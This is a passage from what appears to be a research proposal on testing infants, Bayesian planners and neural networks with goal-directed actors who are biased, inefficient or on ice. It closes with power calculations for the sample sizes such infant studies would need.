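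Researchers can't control the range of an infant's experience. They could instead vary the layouts in the eight clips, but if infants then did worse because they took each layout for a new place, researchers would learn little about how variety in everyday life affects infants.

### Giving actors a bias or unfamiliar physics

A planner should do worst on actors that make systematic mistakes. Suppose an actor turns right at every wall, even when going left is two steps shorter. When left is two steps shorter, a planner with β fixed at 1 gives a right turn a probability of 0.12, so its penalty (minus the natural logarithm of that probability) is 2.13. An observer that gives both directions a probability of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69. One that has learned the habit and gives a right turn a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.11.

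The familiarisation clips would show the actor turning right at eight walls. Turning right would be the shorter route at four walls and the longer route at four, so only a habit of turning right would explain all eight clips. The test would use a new layout in which turning right is longer. A second version would change the physics instead. On ice, an actor slides until it hits something, so the quickest route to an object may go past it and back. A planner that doesn't model ice will classify this route as inefficient.

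| Observer | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Planner with fixed efficiency | Confident errors, with a penalty of about 2.1 |
| Planner that estimates efficiency | Uncertainty, with a penalty of about 0.7 |
| Planner with turning habits or ice among its possibilities | Learns from the clips |
| Network trained only on efficient actors | Confident errors, like the first planner |
| Network trained on actors with many other habits | May learn from the clips |

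A narrowly trained network should also make confident errors, so a single test score won't distinguish it from a planner. Researchers should then add 10, 100 and 1,000 training episodes that contain the habit. The network should improve without a change to its design. The planner that lacks the habit can adjust its estimate of β, but will never predict right turns reliably. If the network doesn't improve, or needs so many examples that it is only memorising layouts, its advantage in learning how actors make mistakes is weaker than Rabinowitz and colleagues suggested.

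One planner in the design includes habits or ice among its hypotheses, to test whether the other planners fail only because the experimenters deliberately left these out. If this planner matches the best network, the others failed because they lacked a hypothesis, and Bayesian inference itself is not at fault. The important practical comparison is then between the number of examples a network needs and the work a modeller, or a program that writes planners, must do to find the missing hypothesis.

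Adults would be a better human group than infants, at least to begin with, because they can say how confident they are. An infant's looking time doesn't distinguish a confident error from mild interest. Any observer might also fail on ice because it hasn't learned the physics, so a matching test should use a ball that slides across the ice on its own. Networks should receive positions instead of video, since those that learn from video can't yet be relied on even for ordinary physics.

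### An inefficient actor in a new layout

The earlier studies suggest that infants expect an inefficient actor to become efficient when a new obstacle appears, but not when an old one disappears. Stojnić and colleagues recommend testing different kinds of layout change directly.

In the proposed experiment, 11-month-olds would watch an inefficient actor eight times, with an obstacle present that doesn't block the way. At test, the obstacle would either be gone or be joined by a second one that partly blocks the way. In both cases, the infant would see the actor take the shortest available path or a longer one. A separate group would watch an efficient actor, to confirm that the test clips can produce an expectation.

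| Account | Obstacle removed | Obstacle added |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that assumes all actors are efficient | Surprised by the longer path | Surprised by the longer path |
| Planner that learns how efficient this actor is | Hardly surprised | Hardly surprised |
| Planner that starts again when the place seems new | Hardly surprised | Surprised by the longer path |
| Infants, according to the earlier studies | No expectation | Surprised by the longer path |
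| Networks trained on BIB's efficient actors | Unclear | Unclear |

The planner that starts again would reproduce the conflicting infant results if an added obstacle makes a scene seem like a new place and a missing one doesn't. This assumption is convenient and needs independent evidence, which researchers could get by adding an obstacle far from the actor's path. That would change the layout just as much without affecting the best route. If infants again expected the shortest path, the apparent change of place would be the likely cause. If they didn't, they may expect efficiency only when they see an actor deal with an obstacle.

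The experiment is more exploratory for networks, because BIB's training episodes contain no inefficient actors. A second group of networks should therefore train on episodes with both efficient and inefficient actors. If only this group learns to tell the two apart, the first group failed because its training data lacked inefficient actors.

Infants might also see the detour as the actor's goal. Schachner and Carey argued in 2013 that when people can't explain a movement by its outcome, they take the movement itself to be the goal. An actor whose goal is to swerve is not inefficient, and should keep swerving in any layout that allows it. Moving the object while the actor is on its way would help separate this goal from reaching the object, since an actor that wants the object should change course. The clips also need to be the same length, because infants in BIB looked longer at tasks with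 longer clips, and a detour around an extra obstacle takes time.

### How many infants it would take

The number of infants depends on how big an effect the researchers expect. For a comparison within the same infants, the usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) with a two-sided test at the .05 level. The approximate number is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 7.85 / d²

where d is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across infants. This gives 49 infants for an effect of 0.4 and 196 for an effect of 0.2. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, and allowing for the fact that researchers have to estimate it adds about three infants. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, gives 52 for an effect of 0.4.

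| Question | Infants with usable data |
|---|---|
| Is there an effect, if it is really 0.4? | 52 |
| Is there an effect, if it is really 0.29, as in BIB's object swap? | 96 |
| Is there an effect, if it is really 0.2? | 199 |
| Is an effect of 0.4 in one condition absent in another, with the same infants in both? | About 100 |
| The same question, with different infants in each condition | 200 |
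| Is the effect close enough to zero to ignore (between −0.2 and 0.2)? | 215 |

With 48 infants, BIB had about a 77% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.4, but only a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.29. The experiment with the inefficient actor needs the larger samples because it compares one effect with another. The figure of about 100 assumes that an infant's reactions in the two conditions are unrelated and equally variable. Claiming that infants have no expectation requires even more participants. Brysbaert finds that about 60 are enough for moderate Bayesian evidence of no effect, but strong evidence takes about 720.

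Many infant studies plan for larger effects. In *Statistical Treatment of Looking-Time Data*, Csibra, Hernik and colleagues (2016) estimated a typical effect of 0.667 for successful looking-time experiments, but warned that selective publication may have inflated it. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* used this figure to justify a sample of 32 infants, which would give 95% power. If the real effect were 0.4, the power would be about 59%. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* based its sample of 24 partly on a pilot with eight infants. Brysbaert advises against this because the error in an estimate from such a small pilot can be larger than the effect itself.

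Researchers can improve their chances without testing more infants by analysing the logarithm of looking time. Csibra and colleagues found that whatever makes infants look longer tends to multiply their looking time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. Suppose surprise makes looks 20% longer in two conditions. If infants normally look for 10 seconds in one and 20 in the other, surprise adds two seconds in the first and four in the second. An analysis in seconds could find that the conditions differ in surprise when they don't, which would be a serious error in the experiment with the inefficient actor. The two differences are equal in logarithms. Stojnić and colleagues analysed raw looking times and made their data public, so researchers could start by repeating their comparison of the efficient and inefficient actors in logarithms, which needs no new data.

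Recruitment also has to allow for lost data. BIB's infant study excluded about 12% of its sessions, and *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* excluded 17 infants and kept 32. At those rates, getting usable data from 52 infants would require recruiting 59 to 80, and getting it from 215 would require 244 to 330. Few laboratories could recruit the larger numbers alone, but the 47 laboratories in ManyBabies 2 together tested 521 toddlers.
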